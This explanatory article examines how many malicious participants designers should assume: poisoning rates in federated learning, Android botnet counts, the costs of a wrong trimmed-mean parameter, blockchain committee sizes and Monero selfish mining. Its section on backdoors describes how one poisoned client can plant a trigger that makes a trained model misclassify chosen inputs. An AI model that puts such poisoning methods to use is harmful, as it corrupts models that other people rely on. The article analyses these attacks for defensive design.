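*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the aggregation rules that 14 federated learning platforms provide, nine of them from industry and five from universities. All 14 offer plain averaging, and 11 list no protection against poisoning. The other three are IBM's platform, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower. All three offer Krum, which nearly halved accuracy in Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison, and two also offer Bulyan, a related rule. Chen and colleagues don't list norm bounding for any platform. Operators can add a defence, but the default amounts to assuming that there are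 no attackers (f̂ = 0).

Chen and colleagues also criticise the many attack experiments that place a fixed number of attackers in every round, although a real server picks its clients at random. They calculate that if a server picks 10 of 100 clients each round, 71 of the 100 would have to be compromised for an attacker to control at least four of the ten with 99 per cent probability. Their figure allows the server to pick the same client twice; if it picks ten different clients, 69 are enough. Some attacks also assume that a client can poison several rounds in a row. If the server picks a tenth of the clients each round, the chance that it picks a particular client in five given consecutive rounds is 1 in 100,000.

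An experiment that guarantees four attackers in every round of ten makes the attacker far stronger than a 40 per cent compromise rate alone would. Not every attack needs such regular access, so the example casts doubt on the experiments that assume it but not on the threat of poisoning in general.

Chen and colleagues treat 1 to 10 per cent as the practical range in their own tests. This is 10 to 1,000 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed, and it is not based on a count of infected devices either. Chen and colleagues simulate 100 clients, so the smallest attack they could have studied is one compromised client, or 1 per cent.

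Attack papers still use the older figures. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) assume that 20 per cent of clients are malicious unless they state otherwise. They acknowledge that in a system of a million clients this means controlling about 200,000 devices, and suggest that malware could spread to that many without the devices having to coordinate. They chose 20 per cent because earlier research found that a successful attack typically needs about that share. The figure therefore reflects how many clients an attacker would want, and an operator who adopts it as f̂ is assuming that every attacker can control enough clients to succeed.

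### Infected devices, counted

Google publishes figures on how many Android devices carry what it calls potentially harmful apps. Among devices that installed apps only from Google Play, the average was 0.09 per cent in 2017 (Google, 2018). For 2018, Google reported 0.08 per cent for these devices and a rate eight times higher for devices that also installed apps from elsewhere. The news site Android Authority, after a correction by Google, gives the second rate as 0.68 per cent for the first three quarters of 2018.

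The lower rate is close to the 0.1 per cent that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for data poisoning, but it covers harmful apps of every kind from every author, while a poisoning attack needs many phones under one party's control. Android also isolates apps from one another, so an app that secretly clicks on adverts cannot necessarily change what the keyboard learns. The share of phones available to a single attacker should therefore be smaller. However, Google can only count the harmful apps it detects, so the rate itself may be an underestimate.

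Later figures are less useful for this purpose. The rate on Google's *Android ecosystem security* page covers only harmful apps from Google Play, on devices with the built-in scanner, Play Protect, switched on. In its review of 2025, Google reported that Play Protect scans more than 350 billion apps a day, which doesn't show how many phones are infected.

Botnets provide a better test, because one party controls many devices. Google (2025) described BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of more than 10 million compromised devices, many of them internet-connected televisions. These devices run the open-source version of Android without Google's certification or protections, and criminals had installed the malware before they were sold. Another botnet, Kimwolf, infected more than 2 million Android devices, mostly unofficial televisions and set-top boxes, according to The Hacker News' *Kimwolf Android Botnet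 Infects Over 2 Million Devices via Exposed ADB* (2026). Most of them had a debugging connection open that required no password.

Certification does not always help. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet*, the manufacturer Videostrong deliberately built a backdoor into set-top boxes and sold access to criminals. The botnet included more than 1.3 million boxes when Google and its partners shut it down in autumn 2026. Videostrong had been an approved maker of Android devices, and invidis' *Cybersecurity* (2026) cites Plume, one of the partners, as saying that certified devices were affected too.

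In the one large network made up of phones, the company IPIDEA paid developers to include its software in more than 600 ordinary apps, and the software routed other people's internet traffic through the phones. The News International's *9 million Android phones hijacked worldwide in hacker network* puts the number of phones at more than nine million.

Percentages require a total, and there is no exact one. Android Authority reports that one of Google's fraud protections covered 2.8 billion Android devices in 2025. That total leaves out uncertified devices, so the following shares are only a rough guide:

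| Network | Devices | Share of 2.8 billion | Mostly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BADBOX 2.0 | over 10 million | 0.36% | uncertified televisions and similar devices |
| IPIDEA | over 9 million | 0.32% | phones |
| Kimwolf | over 2 million | 0.07% | unofficial televisions and set-top boxes |
| XCPE | over 1.3 million | 0.05% | set-top boxes |

Even if no device belonged to two networks, the four together would come to 0.8 per cent. An assumption of 25 per cent is about 30 times that, and these counts do not support it for a system that admits only real devices.

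The counts also make 0.01 per cent look low as an upper limit, since every network in the table is at least four times larger. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026) explains that the XCPE backdoor ran with system privileges and switched off Play Protect. Model poisoning requires this kind of access. The operator did not have to buy and root each device for $25, because the manufacturer had built the access in and was selling it. This makes Mozaffari and colleagues' assumption of a cheap market in hijacked devices look more realistic than an estimate based on buying phones one by one.

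The table is weaker evidence for Gboard itself. Set-top boxes are unlikely to help train a phone keyboard, and IPIDEA's software used a phone's connection, which does not prove that it could control other apps. Such software could be more dangerous if an app that contained it also took part in federated learning, since both would run in the same app. If a model learned viewing habits from set-top boxes, though, BADBOX 2.0 would make up much more than 0.36 per cent of its clients, because there are far fewer boxes than Android devices.

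Location also affects the compromised share. Most XCPE infections were in Malaysia, Brazil, Iraq, Mexico and Taiwan, according to invidis, and most Kimwolf infections were in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. If a model is trained only on devices in Brazil, the share of those devices that are compromised could therefore be well above the world average.

For a phone app that can verify its clients, 1 per cent looks like a sensible assumption. It is higher than the four networks' combined share, and norm bounding kept the loss at that fraction below 1 point in most of Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests. Assuming 0.01 per cent would save almost no computation, because norm bounding takes about as much as a plain average.

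### Backdoors may need fewer phones

All the fractions that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose are for untargeted attacks. A targeted attack changes the model's answer only for inputs the attacker has chosen. For example, a backdoor can make the model misread any picture with a certain mark on it and work normally otherwise. The attacker has to outweigh the honest clients only on inputs about which they have little or no data.

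A single malicious client can be enough to make a model give a false answer. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite an experiment in which one attacker made a model trained by plain averaging of client updates misclassify a chosen example every time. Zhang and colleagues say the same method typically uses a single client, which alternates between training for the false answer and making its update look ordinary.

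In a large system, however, the server must first pick that client. If it chooses 5,000 phones a round from a billion, it picks any particular phone about once in 200,000 rounds. An attacker with 0.01 per cent of the phones would have one chosen every two rounds on average, which is few for an attack on overall accuracy but may be plenty for a backdoor.

Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks with randomly picked clients, uneven data and unreliable connections. The attacks were much less dependable than under the usual laboratory conditions. On one set of tabular data, one attack kept working well while three others mostly failed. On another, an attack succeeded at one fraction of malicious clients but also ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, which an operator would probably notice. But on photographs and two collections of text, several attacks still succeeded most of the time.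 The server used plain averaging with no defence, the default on most of the platforms the researchers examined.

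## What it costs to guess the number of bad agents too high or too low

Ten thermometers in one room report 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22 and 100 degrees. The first nine work correctly, and their average is 20. The plain mean of all ten is 28, and it would be about 100,000 if the faulty one had reported a million. A trimmed mean with f̂ = 1 drops the lowest and highest values and averages the other eight, which gives 20.25. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, is 20. Neither the trimmed mean nor the median would change if the 100 were a million.

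Suppose a second thermometer fails, and its reading changes from 22 to another 100. Trimming one value from each end keeps one of the two false readings, and the result jumps to 30. Trimming two from each end (f̂ = 2) gives 20.17, and the median is still 20.

Leaving out values that look wrong can fail because a false value also inflates the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far out a value lies. In the first set of readings, 100 is only 2.84 standard deviations from the mean, and no value among ten can be more than 2.85 away. A rule that removes everything beyond three standard deviations would therefore keep the false reading even if it were a million. Hampel (2001), in *Robust statistics*, warns that the most common rejection rule can barely detect one distant outlier among ten values.

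Hampel recommends looking first at a statistic's breakdown point, the fraction of arbitrary errors it can tolerate. The breakdown point is 0 for the mean and one half for the median. For a trimmed mean it is roughly f̂/n, so the designer sets it by choosing f̂.

### Trimming when nobody lies

Trimming honest reports costs less accuracy than the number of dropped values suggests, because those values still help to determine which ones are in the middle. Statisticians express the loss as efficiency: a rule with 80 per cent efficiency needs 100 reports to match the mean of 80. For a large number of honest reports that follow a normal distribution, the standard formulas give:

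| Share trimmed from each end | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 94% |
| 33% | 78% |
| Nearly 50% (the median) | 64% |

The mean performs best here only because the distribution is exactly normal. Even careful measurements of real data include more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. According to Hampel, the mean's avoidable loss on high-quality data is more often 10 to 50 per cent, or even 100 per cent, than under 10 per cent. A little trimming can therefore improve accuracy even when every agent is honest.

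Hampel also gives an old rule of thumb that gross errors, or plainly wrong values, typically make up 1 to 10 per cent of routine scientific data collected without the utmost care. In medicine the share can easily exceed 20 per cent, while a few data sets with thousands of values contain no visible errors. Spot checks in the 1960s and early 1970s had found similar rates. For example, 5 per cent of seismogram readings were certain errors and another 2 per cent were suspected errors.

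For agents that report measurements, this rule of thumb gives a reasonable first guess at f̂ when nobody has counted the errors. Trimming 10 per cent from each end reduces efficiency by about 6 per cent at most if the data are normal. But the rule describes honest mistakes and can't be used to estimate how many agents an attacker might control.

### Two kinds of wrong guess

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out what happens when f̂ differs from f. (Their paper is separate from the survey of platforms by Chen, Zhao and colleagues.) They use a definition of robustness from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. Out of n reports x₁, …, xₙ, take any group S of n − f that might be the honest ones, and let x̄ be the group's average. A rule A is robust to f bad agents, with coefficient κ,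 if for every such group

‖A(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (the variance of the reports in S).

The left side is the squared error, the squared distance between the rule's answer and the honest average. The variance is the average squared distance of the honest reports from x̄. The condition must hold for every possible group because the server does not know which agents are honest.

Chen and colleagues prove that some rules, including the trimmed mean, have no finite κ if f̂ is too low. Suppose eight honest agents out of ten report 0 and two bad ones report 1. With f̂ = 1, trimming leaves seven 0s and one 1, so the result is 1/8. The honest reports have zero variance, so κ times the variance is also zero, and the condition fails for every κ. If the bad agents had reported a million instead of 1, the error would have been 125,000.

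The same can happen over a whole training run. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which every honest client has the same simple task and the same best answer, while the bad clients send ever larger numbers. The model then moves away from that answer without limit, for any starting point and any constant step size. A wrong f̂ cannot break the median, though, because the median does not use f̂.

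If f̂ is too high, the error stays bounded but may be larger than necessary. Suppose seven of ten agents report 0 and three report 1. A rule built for f̂ = 3 must return exactly 0, because the seven zeros may be all the honest reports, and in that case the definition allows no error. But if all ten agents are honest, the right answer is 0.3. The squared error is then 0.09 and the variance of the reports is 0.21, so κ must be at least 0.09/0.21, or 3/7. The same argument for any numbers gives

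κ ≥ f̂ / (n − f − f̂), if f̂ ≥ f.

With 100 agents, one of them bad, this minimum is:

| f̂ | Minimum κ | Minimum worst-case error, in standard deviations of the honest reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The last column is the square root of the one before it. If the honest reports have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, any rule built for 33 bad agents will be off by at least 1.4 degrees in some cases. If their standard deviation is 0.1 degrees, that minimum falls to 0.07 degrees. Overestimating f therefore adds little error when honest agents report nearly the same thing, and none when they report exactly the same thing. Identical copies of one program may come close to exact agreement, but they are also the agents most likely to fail together.

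In training, the relevant variance is that of the honest clients' gradients, the directions in which their data would move the model. Chen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the same factor, f̂/(n − f − f̂), times a bound on this variance limits how close training can get to the best model, however many rounds it runs.

### How much weight the bounds can bear

Chen and colleagues also prove that one rule has a κ of at most 84 times the minimum. The rule first replaces each report with the average of its n − f̂ nearest reports, a step devised by Allouah and colleagues, and then applies Krum. The factor of 84 matters when a designer compares particular values of f̂. With 100 agents, one of them bad, the rule's κ at f̂ = 1 is guaranteed to be at most 84/98, or 0.86. The minimum κ at f̂ = 33 is only 0.50, so the two bounds alone do not prove that a rule built for 33 bad agents must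 do worse than this one. They prove that only for rules built for 46 or more.

The evidence for the trimmed mean is firmer when no agent is bad. For that case, Chen and colleagues cite *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025), which gives a coefficient κ of f̂/(n − f̂). This is exactly the minimum. With 100 honest agents, κ rises from 0.01 at f̂ = 1 to 0.49 at f̂ = 33.

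These are worst-case errors, and the error on ordinary data can be much smaller. If 100 honest reports follow a normal distribution, the trimmed mean with f̂ = 33 has an expected squared error of about 0.003 times their variance, some 170 times less than the worst case. Trimming both ends of a symmetric distribution barely shifts the mean because the effects of removing high and low values roughly cancel. The worst case arises when an honest minority differs from the majority in one direction, like the three agents that reported 1. If most users of a phone keyboard type in English and some in Spanish, a high f̂ could remove much of what the Spanish speakers' phones contribute.

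### Wrong guesses in experiments

Researchers had noticed the trade-off before anyone proved these bounds. Jin, He and Dai (2019), in *Distributed Byzantine Tolerant Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Era of Big Data*, simulated 50 workers that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Each worker averaged its model with the models closest to its own, leaving out as many models as the assumed number of bad workers. Accuracy fell quickly once there were more bad workers than assumed. When fewer than 25 workers were bad, assuming 25 gave better results than assuming 45. Assuming too many did little harm if each worker had plenty of its own data, since it could then do without some honest workers' models.

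Chen and colleagues ran a more systematic test with 16 clients and the CIFAR10 photographs. They combined the clients' updates with a trimmed mean, and the bad clients sent random noise. The table gives the model's accuracy for some of their settings. The photographs fall into ten classes, so labelling them at random would score about 10 per cent.

| f̂ | No bad clients, similar data | No bad clients, very different data | Four bad clients, similar data | Four bad clients, very different data |
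|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 65.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 79.5% | 62.3% | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 51.9% | 25.7% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 48.5% | 75.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 77.9% | 43.4% | 74.0% | 43.7% |

When four clients are bad, assuming only three loses 43 to 50 points. Assuming seven loses 2 points if the honest clients have similar data and 11 if their data are very different. When no client is bad, assuming seven loses 2 points with similar data and 22 with very different data.

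How likely bad clients must be before protection is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how similar the clients' data is. Suppose either no clients or exactly four are bad, the designer is choosing between f̂ = 0 and f̂ = 4, and only average accuracy matters. Then f̂ = 4 is the better choice if the chance of four bad clients is above about 3 per cent when the data is similar, or above 28 per cent when it is very different. A full decision rule would also have to account for how serious a ruined model is.

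Setting f̂ too low does not always ruin the result. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) fixed the share of false data at 20 per cent and varied the assumed share from 1 to 46 per cent. Most rules performed almost equally well across that range, and only one got worse when the assumed share was too low. Some of the rules remove suspicious points in repeated passes until the data pass a test, so a low assumption mainly means more passes. The trimmed mean trims only once, yet it was not the rule that got worse. The false data were therefore probably not extreme, since a few enormous values would get through a 1 per cent trim.

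### Rules that do not need the number

The median needs no f̂, but it behaves much like a trimmed mean with the largest possible f̂ and adds about as much error. With 100 honest agents, its κ is 0.96. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give an example of a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, a gap that more reports would not close. They also trained a model without attackers on handwritten digits, where one class made up about half of the data, the next a quarter, and so on. Under two kinds of median, the model reached only 75 per cent accuracy, the combined share of the two most common classes, because it had learned little about the others.

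Karimireddy and colleagues propose centred clipping instead. It resembles norm bounding, but it keeps each update within a set radius of an estimate of the average, such as the previous round's result. With a suitable radius, the bound on the squared error is proportional to the fraction of bad agents, so it falls to zero when there are none. The proof covers fractions up to 10 per cent, and its constant of 4,000 is too large for the bound to be useful in predicting the size of the error. In their tests, accuracy hardly changed as the radius went from 0.1 to 1,000. In *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) studied clipping updates before the server applies a robust rule. They found that a fixed limit helped against some attacks but was useless or even harmful against others, and they propose a limit that adapts.

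An agent with its own data can also check what others send, which a server without data cannot do. In a second method from Jin and colleagues, a worker accepts another's model only if a test on its own data suggests that the other model is better. This works even when 45 of the 50 workers are bad. When few are bad, it is about 2 per cent less accurate than their first method given the exact number of bad workers, because the test also rejects some useful models.

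Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, offer a more general way to avoid choosing f̂. The designer runs the same rule with several values of f̂ and compares the answers. For the ten thermometers with two false readings, the trimmed mean gives:

| f̂ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 35.8 | 30 | 20.17 | 20.25 | 20 |

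Suppose the rule guarantees an error of at most half a degree for each bad agent it allows for, provided that f̂ is not too low. The answers for 2, 3 and 4 are then compatible, but the answer for 1 is not, because 30 and 20.17 cannot both be within about a degree of the truth. The method picks the smallest f̂ whose answer is compatible with those for all larger values, which here is 2. Jain and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most three times what the rule guarantees when the designer knows the actual number of bad agents. A more elaborate version reduces this factor to two, and no method of this kind can do better.

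To use the method, a designer needs to know how large an error to expect at each f̂, which depends on how much honest reports vary. Jain and colleagues show that if both the variance and the number of bad agents are unknown, no method can give such a guarantee in general. If nine agents report 0 and one reports 21, that last agent may be lying, or honest agents may report 21 a tenth of the time. The same ten reports fit both cases, but the right answer is 0 in the first and 2.1 in the second.

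## Randomly drawn committees: how size grows with the assumed fraction

A server that averages reports needs only one message from each agent, but agents that have to agree among themselves must exchange many more. In a protocol like PBFT, where every server sends a message to every other, 100,000 servers would send about 10 billion messages in a single step. Large networks therefore often let a small, randomly drawn committee decide for everyone. A committee of 100 sends about 10,000 messages in the same step, and the other 99,900 servers only have to check the result.

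A randomly drawn committee can have a larger fraction of hostile members than the population it is drawn from. Suppose 20 per cent of the servers are hostile and the committee's protocol fails once a third of its members are. A committee of ten fails if it has four or more hostile members, which happens in 12 per cent of draws. A committee of 100 fails if it has 34 or more, which happens about once in 1,400 draws. Larger committees tend to resemble the population more closely, and how large they must be depends on the hostile fraction the designer assumes.

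### How many members are enough

If a fraction p of a very large population is hostile, the chance that a committee of n has at least k hostile members is the binomial tail

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i members out of n. A computer can add this up easily, but the formula does not make it obvious how n depends on p. A standard bound does. If the committee fails once a share a of its members is hostile, and a is larger than p, then

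chance of failure ≤ exp(−n·D), with D = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

The relative entropy D measures how far the committee's tolerance limit a lies from the population's adversary fraction p. It is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. Each extra member multiplies the bound by e⁻ᴰ, so when D is large, each one adds a lot of safety.

For a committee that fails at one third hostile, with a failure chance of at most 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion), the bound gives these sizes:

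| Hostile share of population | D | Sufficient committee size | Reduction in the bound per extra member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.905 | 31 | 60% |
| 10% | 0.201 | 138 | 18% |
| 20% | 0.0487 | 569 | 4.8% |
| 25% | 0.0174 | 1,600 | 1.7% |
| 30% | 0.0026 | 10,700 | 0.26% |

When p is close to a, D is roughly (a − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), so halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the required committee size. If 32 per cent of agents are hostile, the committee needs about 68,000 members. If one third are hostile, no committee is large enough, because about half of all draws would fail regardless of size.

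Setting a stricter failure target adds far fewer members to the committee than assuming a higher hostile fraction. Making failure a thousand times less likely takes 8 more members when the assumed hostile fraction is 1 per cent and 142 more when it is 20 per cent. Raising the assumed fraction from 20 to 30 per cent takes about 10,000 more.

The exact binomial tail allows committees about a tenth smaller than those in the table, with 28 members instead of 31 at an assumed fraction of 1 per cent and about 510 instead of 569 at 20 per cent. Cruder versions of the bound give larger committees than the table. A common textbook form, exp(−δ²np/(2 + δ)) with δ = a/p − 1, gives 832 members at 20 per cent.

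The binomial also assumes that each seat is drawn independently from an unlimited population. If the committee is a sizeable part of the population, the right formula is the hypergeometric distribution, because no agent can be drawn twice. With M hostile agents among N, the chance that a committee of n contains exactly i of them is C(M, i) C(N − M, n − i)/C(N, n). For example, if two of ten agents are hostile, a committee of seven that can tolerate two hostile members can never fail, yet the binomial puts its chance of failure at 15 per cent. *The Power of Random Choice* (Granström and Olsson, 2026) uses the hypergeometric distribution to choose quorums for anonymous committees that endorse public records of keys and certificates. Blockchain designers have used both distributions, according to *How to generate a fault-resilient network at a lower cost* (2023), which derives tighter committee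 sizes than earlier work.

### What four blockchain designs assume

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many parties keep jointly. *Algorand* (Gilad, Hemo and colleagues, 2017) describes a cryptocurrency in which a user's chance of a committee seat is proportional to the money in the user's account. *OmniLedger* (Kokoris-Kogias, Jovanovic and colleagues) and *RapidChain* (Zamani, Movahedi and Raykova, 2018) split the record into parts, called shards, and give each shard its own committee. Ethereum divides its validators, the participants who vote on new blocks of transactions, into new committees every 6.4 minutes, and eth2book's *Committees* explains how Ethereum's developers settled on a minimum committee size.

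| Design | Assumed hostile share | Committee fails at | Committee size | Failure target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorand (2017) | 20% of the money | about a third | 2,000, and 10,000 for the final vote | 5 × 10⁻⁹ (for the 2,000) |
| OmniLedger | 25% of validators | a third | 600 | 10⁻⁶ |
| RapidChain | a third of nodes | a half | about 250 | over 4,500 years to failure |
| Ethereum | a third of validators | two thirds | at least 128 | 2⁻⁴⁰ per committee |

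RapidChain and Ethereum assume the largest fraction of attackers but have the smallest committees, because their committees can tolerate a larger hostile share. With 25 per cent of the population hostile and a target failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, raising the share a committee can tolerate from a third to a half cuts the sufficient size from 1,600 to 193. RapidChain can tolerate the larger share only if messages within a committee arrive within a known time.

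Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues chose 25 per cent because earlier designs had assumed a similar figure, and they call the choice pessimistic. Their system could tolerate almost a third, but it would perform worse. For weaker attackers, they give shard sizes of 4 members at 1 per cent hostile, 25 at 5 per cent and 70 at 12.5 per cent. By the binomial formula, shards of 25, 70 and 600 each fail about two or three times in a million draws, close to the target. A shard of 4 fails 592 times in a million, the same risk as for a four-server PBFT system at that rate. A shard of 10 would fail about as rarely as the larger ones.

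The higher assumption required larger shards, which reduced throughput and slowed confirmation. With 1,800 machines, a designer can form 25 shards of 70 or three of 600. The 25 smaller shards processed 13,000 transactions a second in tests. Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues estimate that they would need about 4,200 machines to process 4,000 a second, roughly Visa's average, against a 25 per cent attacker. Confirming a transaction took 14.5 seconds with shards of 600, against 8 seconds with shards of 70.

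For small payments, they offer a compromise in which a small group provisionally confirms a payment in 4.5 seconds, then a larger group checks it again within about a minute and can identify anyone who approved a bad payment. This seems a better way to save time than assuming fewer attackers for every payment, because a coffee shop can accept more risk than a bank transferring millions.

Algorand's committees are larger than the size table requires at 20 per cent, even though their failure target is looser. One reason is that every unit of money enters its own lottery, so both the committee's size and its number of honest members vary. A vote passes with the support of more than 1,370 members, which is 68.5 per cent of the expected 2,000. The honest members, 1,600 on average, must number more than 1,370, or hostile members could block a decision by staying silent. Hostile members plus half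 of the honest ones must not exceed 1,370, or two conflicting blocks could both pass. The votes that prove a block's approval take up 300 kilobytes, almost a third the size of a one-megabyte block.

Gilad and colleagues defend the 20 per cent by analogy with wealth in the United States, where the richest 0.1 per cent of people own about 20 per cent of the total, so an equivalent attack would need 300,000 of them to collude. The analogy is weak because ownership of a new currency can be far more concentrated than national wealth. None of the four designs bases its fraction on a measurement, although observers can sometimes measure an attacker's share of a live blockchain, as they did with Monero in 2025.

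Algorand's *Security Model* still assumes that at least 80 per cent of the online stake is honest and notes that a lower share would require larger committees. Online stake is the money whose owners have signed up to vote. If half of all the money is online, an attacker needs 10 per cent of the total to hold 20 per cent of the votes.

The committee sizes have changed since 2017, however. Algorand's specification now lists expected sizes of 2,990 for the first vote on a block and 1,500 for the vote that certifies it. The committees that deal with delays have between 500 and 6,000 members. In the forum thread *Consensus parameters*, a user named mostafa asked where the numbers came from. He had found only a code comment crediting "Georgios' new analysis", and the person who replied did not know how they had been calculated either.

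Benhamouda, Blum and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Real-World Security of the Algorand Blockchain*, later calculated how secure these committee sizes are. With 20 per cent of the stake hostile, the chance that hostile members can force conflicting results in the first vote, or fill a quorum by themselves in any later one, is at most 2⁻¹²⁸ per attempt to agree on a block. The bounds are much weaker for the risk that too few honest members are drawn to reach a quorum. For two of the committees that restart a stalled vote, the bound is only 2⁻¹², or 1 in 4,096. It is sensible to guard less strictly against a missed quorum, because it usually causes a delay, while two conflicting blocks could let someone spend the same money twice.

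Ethereum's minimum committee size of 128 comes from a calculation by its co-founder Vitalik Buterin. He found that 111 members were enough to keep an attacker with a third of the validators from winning two thirds of a committee, except with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. The developers rounded up to 128, the next power of two. eth2book shows that the exact minimum is 109, and the exponential bound would give 120. According to eth2book, the wide margin at 128 is useful because an attacker might gain some influence over the random draw.

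The minimum committee size no longer matters much, because up to 64 committees now vote together on each block. Ethereum's developers originally intended each committee to look after one shard, but they dropped that plan. SSV Network's *Properties of Ethereum Validators* puts the number of validators at close to 1.1 million, which works out to about 540 per committee and 34,000 per block. The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will add a committee that checks whether block builders deliver the contents of their blocks on time (Frances, *Ethereum News*, 2026). In late November, Glamsterdam had no launch date for the main network (The Block, *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15*, 2026).

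### What the calculation leaves out

The binomial distribution gives the chance that a committee is bad when it is drawn. An attacker may instead wait for the draw and then bribe or hack the members. In a population of 10,000 agents with a committee of 100, this attacker needs 34 agents to control a third of the committee, about 0.3 per cent of the population.

Algorand tries to prevent this by keeping the draw secret. Each user runs the lottery privately, and nobody else learns the result until the user votes. The user then deletes the key that signed the vote, so an attacker who breaks in afterwards cannot sign a different vote. Benhamouda and colleagues assume that users replace keys after every message, but find that the deployed software replaces them less often. OmniLedger instead assumes that corrupting a validator takes about as long as the interval between draws, which may be a day.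 Ethereum publishes committee membership, but no more than about 13 minutes ahead. eth2book's *Preset* gives limiting collusion as one reason for the short notice.

Ethereum's sync committee stays in place much longer, for about 27 hours. Its 512 members sign summaries of the chain for programs that cannot follow all of it, including some that move money between blockchains. Even an attacker with half of all validators would win the 342 seats needed to sign a false summary in fewer than one draw in a trillion. Snowfork, a developer of such programs, points out that an attacker with about half of the stake could take over the source of randomness, so the binomial no longer applies at that level. An attacker who bribes members may need much less stake, and the committee's size does not protect against this. Succinct's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Sync Committee* notes that members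 lose no money if two thirds of them sign a false summary, so they can sell their signatures without penalty.

The chance of failure also accumulates over repeated draws. Elastico, an earlier sharded design, used committees of 100 in its experiments. Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues calculate that each committee would have a 2.76 per cent chance of failing against a 25 per cent attacker. With 16 shards, the attacker would have a more than 90 per cent chance of capturing at least one within six rounds of draws. For OmniLedger with 16 shards, daily draws and a 12.5 per cent attacker, they expect one failure in 68.5 years. That figure allows for an attacker who can sometimes reject a draw and try again.

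Ethereum forms up to 2,048 committees every 6.4 minutes, or about 168 million a year. If a third of the validators were hostile throughout, a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of capture per committee would mean one captured committee about every 6,500 years. OmniLedger's target of 10⁻⁶ would mean about 168 a year. A designer should therefore choose an acceptable risk for the system's whole life and divide it by the number of committees it will draw.

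No committee size helps if the assumed fraction suddenly becomes wrong. Many owners let an operator vote with their stake, and a single break-in at that operator can turn all of it hostile at once. Suppose 10 per cent of the stake is hostile and the designer draws committees of 138, which fail less than once in a trillion draws. If an attacker then takes over an operator with another 15 per cent of the stake, about one draw in 58 fails. An honest operator can also cause trouble by going offline. Algorand's first vote needs 2,267 of an expected 2,990 members, or 76 per cent, so if an operator with a quarter of the online stake went offline, most of those votes would fall short.

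## Monero in 2025: an attacker's share measured block by block

Algorand and Ethereum weight participants by the money they own. Bitcoin and Monero, a currency designed to hide who pays whom, weight them by computing power. Their participants, called miners, race to solve a puzzle by trial and error. The winner adds the next block of transactions and collects a reward in new coins. A miner's chance of winning equals its share of the total computing power, or hashrate. Most miners join a pool, which splits the rewards to give members a steadier income.

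In August 2025 a project called Qubic announced that its pool controlled more than half of Monero's hashrate. Other people could check this claim because Monero's blocks are public.

### A half, a third and a quarter

Two miners sometimes solve the puzzle at almost the same time, and the chain splits into two branches. Miners work on the branch they received first until one becomes longer, and then everyone switches to the longer one. The network discards the blocks on the other branch, called orphans, and their finders earn nothing.

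A pool with more than half of the hashrate can eventually build the longest branch. It can therefore ignore everyone else's blocks, take every reward, and keep any payment out of the record. It can also spend the same money twice by replacing the block that held the first payment.

Eyal and Sirer showed in *Majority is not Enough* (2013) that a smaller pool can gain by withholding blocks, a strategy called selfish mining. The pool keeps a new block secret and starts on the next one while the other miners are still working on a puzzle it has already solved. If it finds a second block, it has a safe lead. When the others come within one block, it publishes its longer branch and their work is wasted. If the others find a block while the pool's lead is only one, the pool publishes at once, creating a tie that it may lose along with its block.

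The outcome depends on the pool's share of the hashrate, α, and on γ, the fraction of honest miners who work on the pool's block in a tie. Selfish mining pays better than honest mining when

α > (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ).

The threshold is a third if no honest miners mine on the pool's branch in a tie, a quarter if half do, and zero if all do, because the pool then risks nothing by withholding a block. Eyal and Sirer feared that Bitcoin's threshold was close to zero, since a pool could fill the network with fake nodes that relayed its blocks first. They proposed that miners choose at random between branches of equal length, which would set γ to one half and the threshold to a quarter.

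Both figures assume that each block reaches everyone before anyone finds the next one, and that the pool follows this exact strategy. Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, computed better strategies that lower the threshold under random choice from 25 to 23.2 per cent. When they allowed for network delays, there was no threshold, because a pool of any size could gain something by occasionally refusing to give up a losing branch.

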